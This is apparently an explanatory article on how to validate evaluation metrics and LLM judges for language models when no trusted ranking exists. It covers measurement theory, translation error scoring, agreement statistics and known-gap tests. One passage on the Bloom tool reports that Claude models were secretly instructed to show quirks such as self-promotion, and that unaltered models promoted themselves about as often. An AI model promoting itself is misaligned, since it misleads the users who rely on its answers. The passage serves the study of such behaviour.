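# Validating evaluation metrics for language models when no independent quality ranking exists

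## What it means to validate a metric without a trusted ranking

An evaluation metric for a language model is a fixed procedure that turns the model's outputs into a score. Developers use metrics to decide which version of a model to release, and buyers use them to choose between products. Both need the score to rise and fall with the quality it is meant to measure. The field of meta-evaluation checks whether it does. This is straightforward when somebody already knows which models are better, but nobody knows that for much of the work people now give to language models.

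The procedure includes everything that could change the score: the prompts, the rubric (the instructions for scoring), the rule for combining the results and, in many cases, an LLM judge, a second language model that rates or compares the outputs of the first. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) treat a change to any of these parts as creating a new instrument, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones.

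Some metrics score a model's answers against an answer key. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has one correct number for each problem, and the metric is the share of answers that match. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring, while 17.1% used LLM judges and 13.0% used human ratings. With an answer key, people seldom dispute whether a given answer is right, though they can still ask whether word problems measure mathematical reasoning or careful reading.

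Advice has no answer key. If someone asks whether to take a job in another city, two sensible advisers may recommend different things, and the choice may turn out badly for reasons neither could have foreseen. Summaries are a little easier to evaluate because an editor can write a reference summary for comparison, but a good summary may share few words with it. In safety evaluations, the same refusal can be right for one user and needlessly cautious for another. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) call accuracy undefined for questions of value and judgement. They also consider agreement with human answers a weak substitute, because those answers are uncertain too and a model could reason well without reproducing them. A judge can still use a rubric to score each output out of 100, but the score is not a percentage of correct answers, even though it looks like one.

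### The circularity problem

A metric for comparing models is good if it ranks them in the right order. Checking this requires knowing the right order, which is what the metric is meant to find. Anyone who already knew it would have little use for the metric, except to rank the next model with less work.

That exception covers much of ordinary practice. If a panel of doctors can grade medical summaries at great expense, a metric that reproduces the panel's order at a hundredth of the cost is useful, and testing it on summaries the panel has graded is not circular. The circularity arises when someone asks how good the panel is. Its grades also depend on instructions, a scale and a choice of people, so they need validating for the same reason the metric did. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that abstract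 concepts have no "universally agreed-upon labels or scores" to check against, and that a set of labels may be in common use without anyone having validated it.

*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), a study of how to choose proxy metrics from an archive of past experiments, compares ways of estimating how well a proxy tracks the outcome that matters. Some correct for sampling noise and one does not. To pick the best, the analyst needs a definition of the truth. Whether that definition comes from a model that corrects for noise or from the uncorrected figures, it assumes that its own treatment of noise is right. The remedy is to judge the candidates by a definition that uses none of the inputs on which they differ, and to report the results under every definition, including the circular ones. By the same rule, labels that one company's model wrote are a poor standard for choosing between that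 company's judge and another's.

The lack of a trusted ranking is a problem even with only two human raters. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, measures each rater against a label taken from the other, so that no rater's ratings count as evidence for themselves. This removes the most direct form of circular reasoning, but each rater is still the standard for judging the other.

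*UQ* (2025) shows how much the choice of metric can matter. It tests language models on questions nobody has yet solved. With no answers to score against, it relies on validators, which are language models that judge whether a proposed answer is correct. To see how far the validators could be trusted, the researchers used six of them to rank five models on a different set of questions, which had known answers. Every model came first under at least one validator, and some fell several places under another. The strongest validator recovered the true order, but the researchers needed the answer key to know that. On the unsolved questions, they would have had no basis for choosing among the six validators' rankings.

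A common response is to test the metric where an answer key exists and then use it where none does. *CoEval* (2026), a system that ranks models with a group of LLM judges and no labels, did this with science questions. On these questions, which could be graded without the judges, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with correctness (1 would mean an identical order). It also put three models in the same order as the key, which a random guess would do one time in six. On open-ended summaries, the correlation fell to 0.227, but this was measured against BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text resembles a reference text. The low correlation could mean that the judges are bad at grading summaries or that BERTScore is a bad guide to which summaries are good.

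A ranking of models is a measurement and needs the same defence as a score. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) rejects the idea that the order of models can be trusted even when their scores mean little. It studies coreference, the task of working out which expressions in a text refer to the same thing, and there the ranking of models changed between datasets that were supposed to measure the same ability.

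Physicists once faced the same circular problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can disagree in between. To decide which is right, you have to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, and to learn that, you need a thermometer you already trust. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, recounts how the nineteenth-century experimenter Henri Victor Regnault partly solved this problem by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of one another. These results showed that the mercury thermometers could not all be correct, although they did not prove that the air thermometers were.

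The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes a view of such episodes, due largely to the philosopher Hasok Chang, on which the circularity is real but not vicious. Scientists use inherited standards to build better instruments, and then correct the standards. The same article notes that measurements can agree because they share a bias. For temperature, a theory of heat eventually explained why some thermometers did better than others. Nothing yet does the same for measures of helpfulness or tact, so the comparison is somewhat encouraging for evaluators but doesn't guarantee that this approach will work for them.

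*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) uses "circularity problem" in a different sense, for a feedback loop in which a benchmark gradually changes what people count as the ability, until passing the test and having the ability are the same thing by definition. That loop would develop over time as a field used the benchmark, whereas the circularity described above would exist even for a metric that nobody had ever used.

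### Terms from the theory of measurement

Psychologists and educational testers faced these difficulties long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. The *construct* is the quality, such as helpfulness, that a metric's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly. A *criterion* is an outside standard, such as expert ratings, that researchers compare the metric's scores against.

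Researchers must define a construct before they can measure it, and errors in the definition are separate from errors in the measurement. Wallach and colleagues give the example of text that demeans social groups. A researcher might define it by a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal, and then hire people to count those patterns in a model's outputs. If the list left out common slurs, the measure would be poor even if they counted every pattern correctly. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 47.8% of the benchmarks that defined what they measured used a definition that was open to dispute.

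*Reliability* is how consistent a metric's results are when someone repeats the measurement. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes it as the consistency of observed scores "over replications of a measurement procedure", which leaves open what counts as a replication. One kind is running the same prompts again, which can produce different answers because language models usually generate them with some randomness. Another is having the judge grade the same answers twice, and a third is writing new prompts of the same type. A metric can be consistent under one kind of replication and inconsistent under another.

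The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines *validity* as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. By this definition, a metric is valid only for particular interpretations and uses. Its scores may be good evidence about which model writes clearer summaries but poor evidence about which one a hospital should buy. *Construct validity*, which matters most here, is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds a stricter view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in the results. On his view, if there is no single thing called overall helpfulness, no metric of it can be valid, however useful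 people find the scores.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. If a bathroom scale always reads 3 kilograms too heavy, a person who steps on it ten times gets ten nearly identical wrong readings. Detecting the error requires a criterion, such as a known weight, rather than more readings. The scale still shows correctly which of two people is heavier, because the 3 kilograms cancel out when one reading is subtracted from the other. Similarly, if an LLM judge takes five points off every answer, the deduction does not affect comparisons between models.

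A metric can give consistent scores and still rank models in the wrong order if its errors favour some models over others. LLM judges, for example, are known to favour longer answers, which inflates the scores of models that write at length. For ranking, this kind of error is far more dangerous than a large error that affects every model equally, because an equal error leaves the order unchanged.

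*Sensitivity* is how much the score changes when quality changes. A scale that rounds to the nearest 5 kilograms will usually miss the effect of a week's diet, and a judge that gives almost every answer four out of five can similarly miss many differences in quality.

A metric can score a single output, at the *segment level*, or a whole model, at the *system level*, usually by averaging over many outputs. Gautam and colleagues, for instance, have a judge grade each conversation from 0 to 4 and convert the mean to a score out of 100. Averaging over hundreds of prompts cancels random errors, so a judge whose mistakes are large but random can be nearly useless on a single answer and still quite good at ordering models. Averaging doesn't remove a small bias towards one model's style, even if the bias barely shows on any one answer.

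### A gap of 1.5 points

Suppose a developer gives two models the same 400 prompts and an LLM judge scores every answer out of 100. Model A averages 72.0 and model B averages 70.5. The difference between two models' scores on one metric is the *metric delta*, here 1.5 points. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' scores on prompt $i$, the delta is also the average of the per-prompt differences:

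$$\Delta = \frac{1}{400}\sum_{i=1}^{400}(a_i - b_i) = 1.5$$

Those differences have a standard deviation of 15 points, meaning that they typically lie about that far from their average, so B beats A on many of the prompts. What would justify saying that A is better?

First, the score has to reflect something other than chance. Another 400 prompts of the same kind would have produced a different delta, perhaps 3 and perhaps a little below zero, and so might a second run on the same prompts. In the Norwegian safety audit by Gautam and colleagues, a similar gap of 1.4 points was smaller than the spread between reruns. The standard error estimates how much a delta would vary from sample to sample. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

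Even if the gap holds up, it may reflect something other than quality. A may write longer answers, or format them in a way the judge favours. Increasing the number of prompts from 400 to 40,000 would not resolve this doubt, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how much higher the judge scores A, even if the difference is due to length.

A real difference in quality may also be too small to matter. Users might not notice a 1.5-point gap between A and B on travel tips, but the same gap could determine which one to use if it comes from a few prompts on which B gave dangerous medical advice. The number of points is a poor guide to importance, since a lenient rubric compresses scores and a harsh one spreads them out. A standardised effect size, which divides the difference by a measure of spread, removes the dependence on the scale but doesn't measure how serious the consequences are.

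Statistics can deal with much of the doubt about noise. A trusted ranking would have helped with the doubt about quality, and without one researchers rely on four kinds of substitute evidence. Those who can recruit people to rate outputs check whether the metric agrees with them, as *When Empathy Misses the Goal* does with its LLM judge. Safety auditors such as Gautam and colleagues use known-gap tests, which check whether a metric separates models or texts whose order of quality is already known. Psychologists, and economists such as Alexander and Kling, use construct validation, which checks whether scores change with the factors that theory predicts should affect them and stay the same otherwise. Other researchers infer a ranking without any labels, using the models' judgements of one another and the patterns of agreement among them, as in *CoEval* and *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework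 for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026).

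## The case for agreement with human ratings

People read what language models write, so the quality of a translation or a piece of advice is how well it serves its readers. If careful readers who know the subject keep preferring one model's summaries while a metric ranks another model higher, it is hard to see how the metric could be right. On this view, validating a metric means collecting careful human judgements and measuring how closely its scores match them.

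One objection to relying on human ratings is that they need validating too. Defenders can answer that a good rating procedure leaves evidence for others to inspect. If a translator underlines a word and labels it a mistranslation, any other translator can accept or dispute that claim, which they couldn't do with a bare score of 70 out of 100. The final score is then based on many small judgements about particular words, which are easier to get right than one overall verdict. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in machine translation, mainly through WMT, an annual conference that runs competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them.

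### How experts mark errors

The procedure is called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) and came out of European research projects in the 2010s. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for general machine translation. A professional translator reads each segment, usually a sentence, with the whole document in view. The translator highlights every error, up to five per segment, and gives each one a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or local conventions such as currency formats) and a severity. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor one is a small imperfection, and a neutral one is a matter of taste.

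Each major error adds 5 penalty points, each minor error adds 1, and neutral errors add nothing. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1 because software can easily fix them, but leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma" counts as major because it changes the meaning. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors gets the maximum of 25 points.

Suppose three translators rate the same segment. The first marks a mistranslated verb and an awkward phrase, for 6 points. The second marks only the verb, for 5 points. The third also marks only the verb but considers it a minor error, for 1 point. The segment's score is the average of the three, 4, and a system's score is the average over all its segments. Lower scores are better.

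Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it separated the systems well and kept their ranking stable when they resampled the data. These statistical reasons do not show that readers mind one mistranslation as much as five clumsy phrases, and a hospital might want a much heavier penalty for mistranslations.

They then had professional translators mark errors in translations from WMT's 2020 competition, ten sets from English to German and ten from Chinese to English, including some by human translators. The results overturned WMT's official rankings, which came from 0-to-100 ratings by researchers and translators for German and by crowd workers for Chinese. WMT's raters had ranked a deliberately free paraphrase by human linguists last of the ten German translations, but the professionals ranked it third, behind two other human translations and ahead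 of every machine. For Chinese to English, the two human rankings were negatively correlated. Most of the automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' ratings better than WMT's human ratings did.

This is good evidence for expert ratings but not for human ratings in general, because readers without the skill or time to notice errors can be a worse guide than a metric. Experts also differ in strictness. The strictest of the six Chinese–English translators gave 79% more penalty points than the most lenient. But each translator rated all ten systems on the same documents, so most of that difference cancels out when the systems are compared.

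### Reducing agreement to a number

Once every system has a human score and a metric score, a researcher still has to decide how to compare the two columns. Take five invented translation systems and two invented metrics, with the human ratings converted so that higher is better:

| System | Human rating | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 71 | 70 |
| B | 82 | 72 | 90 |
| C | 76 | 68 | 69 |
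| D | 70 | 60 | 67 |
| E | 69 | 61 | 68 |

For many years the usual choice was the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points would lie to a straight line if one plotted the metric's scores against the human ratings. If $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the human and metric scores of system $i$, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ their averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

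A value of 1 means a perfect rising line and 0 means no linear relation. Metric 1 gets 0.96 and metric 2 gets 0.57.

One very bad system can make the Pearson correlation between a metric's scores and human ratings almost meaningless. Suppose human raters give five systems 80, 79, 78, 77 and 40, and a metric gives them 77, 78, 79, 80 and 40. The metric reverses the order of the top four systems, yet the correlation is 0.99, because the fifth system's scores are so far from the others that they largely determine the result. Without that system, the correlation is −1. Even a poor metric can usually identify a very bad translation system, but developers mostly need help comparing the best systems, which are close in quality.

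Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy avoid this problem by using only the order. Five systems form ten pairs. In the table above, both metrics agree with the human ratings on eight of those pairs and reverse two, A with B and D with E. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order, 8/10 = 0.8. Kendall's tau subtracts the reversed pairs before dividing:

$$\tau = \frac{8-2}{10} = 0.6$$

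When there are no ties, tau is always twice the pairwise accuracy minus one, so the two carry the same information on different scales. Random guessing gives an average pairwise accuracy of 0.5 and an average tau of 0. In the example with the hopeless system, pairwise accuracy is 0.4 and tau is −0.2, which is a much fairer description of that metric.

With only five systems, neither number is strong evidence. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 agree with the human ranking on at least eight of the ten pairs, so a random order would do this well about 12% of the time. The human ranking also has sampling error. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reproducing the system order from their full data with an average tau of 0.9 would take 951 expert ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

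Pairwise accuracy also treats all pairs alike. The human ratings put A 14 points above D but only 1 point separates D from E, and a metric loses the same amount for reversing either pair. Soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's official system-level measure since 2024, takes into account how sure the ratings are. For each pair, the analyst swaps the two systems' human scores at random within each segment, thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled difference favours the first system by at least as much as the real one did. The resulting p-value is near 0 if the ratings strongly favour the first system, near 1 if they strongly favour the second, and near 0.5 if the pair is a toss-up. The analyst repeats this with the metric's scores and compares the two p-values. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, give the formula for $K$ systems, in which $p^H_{ij}$ comes from the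 human ratings and $p^m_{ij}$ from the metric:

$$\text{SPA} = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left|p^H_{ij}-p^m_{ij}\right|$$

Suppose the human p-value is 0.30 and the metric's is 0.60 for A and B, and they are 0.45 and 0.55 for D and E. The metric loses 0.30 and 0.10 for these reversals instead of a full point each. If the other eight pairs differ by 0.02 each, the total loss is 0.56, and soft pairwise accuracy is 1 − 0.56/10, or about 0.94. A metric can also lose credit on a pair it orders correctly. If the ratings clearly favour A over C, with a p-value of 0.01, and the metric only slightly favours A, with a p-value of 0.40, it loses 0.39. High values need some caution, because a metric with a p-value of 0.5 for every pair would still score at least 0.5.

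### Whether the gaps match

Developers usually take a 4-point lead between models more seriously than a 1-point lead. Rank correlation can't support that judgment because it ignores the size of the gaps. Laban, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Negative Distinction*, therefore also tested metrics on gap correlation. For every pair of models, they calculated the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores, then computed the Pearson correlation between the two lists of differences.

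The two metrics in the table have the same pairwise accuracy and the same tau. But when the lower-rated system's score is subtracted from the higher-rated system's in each pair, the gap correlation is 0.90 for metric 1 and only 0.50 for metric 2. Metric 2 puts B 20 points above A, although the human raters scored B slightly lower, and it puts A and D only 3 points apart, compared with 14 in the human ratings. Someone who used metric 2 to judge how far apart two systems were would often be badly wrong.

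Laban and colleagues found that real metrics can do well on rank correlation with human judgements and poorly on gap correlation, or the reverse. For seven models that write quiz questions, BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text, had a rank correlation of 0.65 but a gap correlation of 0.35. For five summarisation models, ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, had a lower rank correlation than BERTScore (0.55 against 0.65) but a higher gap correlation (0.86 against 0.67).

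Gap correlation depends on which system the analyst subtracts from which. Counting every pair in both directions fixes this, but *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) proves that the result is then the Pearson correlation of the original scores, so the outlier problem returns. Laban and colleagues describe a metric with high gap correlation as well calibrated. That is too generous, because a metric that shrank every human gap to a tenth of its size would have a perfect gap correlation. A high gap correlation can support the claim that a 4-point lead is bigger than a 1-point lead, but it does not show how much better the system with the 4-point lead is, or whether a reader would notice the difference.

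### Single translations and whole systems

The comparisons so far are between whole systems. Some uses need accurate scores for individual outputs, for example to decide which translations a human should correct. Metrics agree much less with human ratings at this level. On English to German, Freitag and colleagues found that the average tau between metrics and expert ratings was 0.64 for systems and 0.23 for segments.

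Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose one system is truly 2 points better than another on every segment, and the metric adds random errors with a standard deviation of 20 points to each comparison. On a single segment, the metric scores the better system higher only 54% of the time. Averaging over 900 segments reduces the standard deviation of the error to about 0.7 points, and the metric then scores the better system higher 99.9% of the time.

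A metric can also rank translations of single sentences well but rank systems badly. Suppose it has almost no random error but gives one system 3 extra points for its style. That bias rarely changes which of two translations scores higher when they differ by 15 points, but it can reverse the ranking of two systems whose true averages are 2 points apart. Good agreement at one level therefore doesn't establish good agreement at the other. In the same 2020 data, the metrics agreed better with experts on German than on Chinese at the system level, and better on Chinese than on German at the segment level.

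Ties matter far more for single segments. Two good translations of a short sentence may both have no errors at all, so the human scores are equal, while a metric that produces numbers like 0.8731 and 0.8729 almost never gives a tie. Counting every such pair as a failure would be harsh, and ignoring them would reward a metric for inventing differences. Until recently, WMT's answer was to treat metric scores within some small distance of each other as tied and to choose the distance that gave the metric its best result. This is tie calibration. The accuracy is then

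$$\text{acc}_{\text{eq}} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} + \text{pairs tied in both}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Dilanni and Deutsch tested this measure with "sentinels", metrics deliberately trained on incomplete information. One sentinel uses only the source text, so it gives all translations of a sentence the same score. On WMT's 2024 English–German data its accuracy was 0.429, because 42.9% of the pairs were tied in the human ratings. BLEU scored 0.431, and the best of the 26 metrics scored 0.542. Another sentinel ranked sixth, although it uses only the translation and so cannot detect a fluent mistranslation.

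Their alternative, Pairwise Difference Pearson, takes the difference between the metric's scores for every two translations of the same segment and does the same with the human scores. It then pools the differences from all segments and computes one Pearson correlation. Large differences count for more than tiny ones, and the sentinel that ignores the source drops to 16th. Dilanni and Deutsch also entered two further rounds of human annotation as if they were metrics, using 2023 English–German data. These ranked first and second under Pairwise Difference Pearson, compared with fifth and eighth under tie-calibrated accuracy. However, one extreme score can distort the result.

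No trusted ranking of metrics exists either, so the same circularity problem arises when judging rankings of metrics. Dilanni and Deutsch had to assume that sentinels belong near the bottom of the ranking and fresh human ratings near the top. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the second depends on people rating translations better than metrics do, which is part of what is in dispute.

### The latest translation results

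WMT's human evaluation has grown very large. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the 2026 release contains 102,060 annotated items from 48 systems, with 561,481 marked errors. The annotators used Error Span Annotation, a cheaper method related to MQM, in which they mark errors as major or minor without categorising them and then score the whole segment on a slider from 0 to 100. The marked errors can still be inspected, but the final score is again an overall impression.

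Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) reported in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that LLM-based metrics led at the system level but did worse on single segments. Three older metrics that compare the output with a human reference translation led on single segments. One of them, chrF, counts shared strings of characters. Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and could not fully explain it.

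*Hy-MT3* (2026), which describes a translation model, reports the official 2026 figures for eight priority language directions alongside those for its own metric, TransRubric. The best soft pairwise accuracy was 0.924, and TransRubric reached 0.920. All the LLM-based metrics clearly beat chrF and two widely used neural metrics, COMET22 and xCOMET. The organisers' paper, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, has the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", so a good judge need not be a large proprietary model. WMT also switched its segment-level measure to Pairwise Difference Pearson, which makes it hard to know how much of any change since 2025 comes from better metrics.

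These are impressive numbers, and for translation they make a strong case that metrics can reproduce a careful human ranking of systems. They apply to the particular systems in the test, though. Shayegh and Kazemi point out that if the competing systems differ mostly in accuracy and hardly at all in fluency, the human ranking will mostly reflect accuracy, and a metric that ignores fluency will look excellent. They measure the balance as

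$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_f^2}$$

where $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_f^2$ are the variances of the systems' accuracy and fluency scores. This balance differs a great deal between WMT datasets. By giving some systems more weight than others, an evaluator can set it deliberately instead of accepting whatever the entrants happened to produce.

Adding a new kind of system can reduce agreement even more. When Freitag and colleagues added two human translations to the seven machine systems in their German data, the metrics' average tau with expert ratings fell from 0.64 to 0.12, because the metrics did not place the human translations clearly on top as the experts had. Metrics that had passed validation on machine output thus failed on better output of a different kind. The same could happen to a metric validated on this year's models and then used to rank next year's.

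### Agreement by chance

Outside translation, people more often validate an LLM judge by asking it which of two answers is better, or whether an answer is acceptable, and reporting how often it agrees with a person. This percentage can be very misleading. Suppose two raters each call 90% of answers "good" at random. They will both say "good" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "bad" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of answers by chance.

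Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the share of answers on which the two raters actually agree, and $p_e$ for the share on which they would agree by luck alone. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

For the two inattentive raters, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0. If they agreed on 91% of answers, kappa would be 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The same 91% would give a kappa of 0.82 if each rater called half the answers good, because chance agreement would then be only 50%. Kappas from datasets with different mixes of labels are therefore not directly comparable.

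Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 LLM judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgements in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers that human experts had also judged, the LLM judges' raw agreement with the experts was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than their kappa. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

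Chance agreement can explain only a small part of the gap, though Norman and colleagues give it as the cause. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, since the possible verdicts are a win for either answer or a tie. By the formula above, 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. For chance alone to lower kappa that far, chance agreement would have to be 71%. A more likely cause is that their raw percentage leaves out comparisons the experts called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. If so, most of the gap comes from the judges handling ties differently from people. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is always better, the average gap was only about 10 points, close to the 9 that chance would produce.

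The audit is still a good argument against trusting a single agreement figure. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 20th out of 21 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it judged the same answers again, with a reliability of 0.992, but it favoured the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whichever answer was there. Bias towards longer answers, a common worry, now looks like a smaller problem, since none of the 21 judges showed more than a trace of it. However, Norman and colleagues used only one set of judging instructions and turned off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could.

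### How often researchers check

If agreement with people is the standard, many researchers do not apply it. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers presented at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 about text generation. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of these papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% between 2020 and 2025.

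Of the 679 papers that used an LLM judge, 254 (37.4%) compared it with human judgements. A lack of human data only partly explains why the others didn't, since 179 of them had both kinds of rating but reported no comparison. In about three quarters of those 179, people and the judge rated at least one of the same qualities. These counts are approximate because the extraction agreed with human readers 88.9% of the time on whether a paper made the comparison. Some of the remaining papers may also have relied on a judge that someone else had validated, which is sensible for a similar task but risky otherwise, given how far Llama fell between two benchmarks.

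Papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as those without one to include human evaluation, after allowing for the year, the task and the conference, so LLM judges do not appear to be replacing human raters. Expense may better explain why papers leave out human evaluation. Methods such as prediction-powered evaluation could reduce that expense by using a small set of human ratings to correct a judge's scores on a much larger set.

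In the comparisons that researchers did publish, LLM judges agreed with people less on specific qualities than on overall quality. Yang and colleagues had people read 70 papers in full. In those papers, the judges' scores had moderately high correlations with human ratings of overall quality, but for fluency and coherence the typical correlation was around 0.4 or lower and varied widely between studies. So a judge validated on overall quality may still be poor at identifying which model writes more coherently.

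## The case for tests with a known answer

Suppose a Norwegian public agency has to decide which of several language models is safest for answering citizens' questions. It has no labelled safety benchmark in Norwegian, cannot afford to build one, and will need to repeat the comparison whenever a developer updates a model. Gautam and colleagues designed their audit for agencies in this position. Their approach relies on the fact that you can show a metric is bad without ranking all the models. A few pairs are enough, provided nobody disputes which model in each pair is better. If a safety metric gives the same score to an ordinary chatbot and to a copy that will help with any crime, it does not measure safety. In the same way, people without a temperature scale could still reject a thermometer that read the same in ice and boiling water, because they already knew which was hotter.

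When one answer in a pair is a deliberately damaged copy of the other, we know which is better without relying on anyone's ratings. If an editor changes the dose in a correct medical answer from 5 milligrams to 50, the new answer is worse, however strict or careless its raters are. Testing a metric on such pairs avoids the circularity of checking one set of judgements against another. It is also cheap, because a language model can damage thousands of answers for far less than experts would charge to rate them.

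Failing a test with a known answer is stronger evidence about a metric than passing one. A metric that cannot tell a good answer from a ruined one is unlikely to do better at comparing two good answers, but one that passes may still compare them poorly. Even with this limitation, an easy way to discard bad metrics would improve on common practice, since most of the papers with LLM judges that Yang and colleagues analysed reported no comparison with human ratings.

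### Known groups in psychological testing

Psychologists call this known-groups validation. *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, which tests a measure of hospital patients' nursing needs, defines it as testing whether a measure can distinguish groups "known to differ on the construct of interest". The researchers expected patients on a combined medical and stroke ward, many of whom had disabilities and several chronic illnesses, to need more basic care than the younger and more mobile patients on a cardiac ward. They also predicted no difference between two stroke wards with similar patients. Testing only the first prediction would not expose a measure that finds differences everywhere.

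The classic account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). One of their examples is a questionnaire about attitudes to the church. Church members should score higher on average than people who never go to church. Membership isn't the same as the attitude, since some people go to please their families, but if the two groups scored alike, the questionnaire would be badly flawed. Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match. If the scores separated the groups perfectly, they would suspect the questionnaire was measuring church attendance.

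Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*. Their questionnaire measures how much people feel that an AI system shares their values. One group of participants watched a self-driving car wait for a safe moment to turn left, and a second group watched one make a risky turn. A third group read a budget travel plan for London, England, and a fourth read a plan in which the AI had mistakenly chosen London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. After the researchers removed careless responses, 658 people remained.

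The questionnaire has two parts. One asks whether the system's actions reflected what the user wanted, and here the differences were large, at 0.81 standard deviations for the cars and 0.96 for the travel plans. A difference of 0.81 means that a random viewer of the careful car gives a higher score than a random viewer of the risky one roughly 72% of the time. The other part asks whether the system understood the user, and it differed by only 0.24 and 0.45, as one would hope, since the scenarios mainly changed what the systems did. When Hegemann and colleagues shortened the questionnaire to six questions, the difference in understanding between the two cars was no longer statistically significant, so a known-groups test can also show what a measure loses when it is shortened.

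The method works with more than two groups. For *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026), experts sorted 40 prompts into four groups of ten by how much basis there was for relying on a recommendation. Six language models then rated the same prompts. Five models' ratings rose across the groups in the expected order, which supports their ratings but not the sixth model's.

### Where known gaps come from

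Researchers who test metrics for language models get their contrasts from four main sources. The easiest is *size*. Developers often release a model in several sizes, trained in similar ways, and the larger ones are usually more capable. In one of the experiments by Gautam and colleagues, Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters averaged 23, 42 and 60 out of 100 on Norwegian safety scenarios. But a 35-billion-parameter model from the same family, which uses only about a tenth of its parameters at a time, scored 57. An evaluator who assumed that more parameters always meant a better model would have blamed the metric. Size is an even weaker guide to safety, because a more capable model may also be better at helping with something harmful.

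*Training checkpoints* are copies of a model that its developer saves during training. A copy from the first few per cent of training writes far worse than the finished model, and the copies in between form a long series with the same architecture. A later copy is reliably better than an earlier one only if the two are far apart in training. Late in training, a developer may teach the model to refuse more requests or write more briefly, which can make a later copy worse at something an earlier one did well.

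A researcher can also *alter a model* so that it behaves worse. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a chosen behaviour. The researchers had no way of knowing the true frequency, so they gave Claude models instructions, hidden from the judge, to show one of ten quirks and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Across 50 conversations per model, the tool clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

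That result complicates the claim that a failed test is enough to reject a metric. The metric had failed because the assumed order was wrong, which only human readers noticed. Someone should therefore check that the gap exists. Reading a few transcripts from each side is usually enough, and is much easier than rating every model.

The fourth source is *damaged outputs*. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) makes answers less factual in steps while keeping them fluent and relevant, which gives a fully ordered set of answers to each question. A metric then has to rank the whole series correctly, which is harder than telling the best answer from the worst. Some metrics tracked the decline well, while others were less sensitive to subtle errors. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) uses a language model to damage reference texts at known levels of severity.

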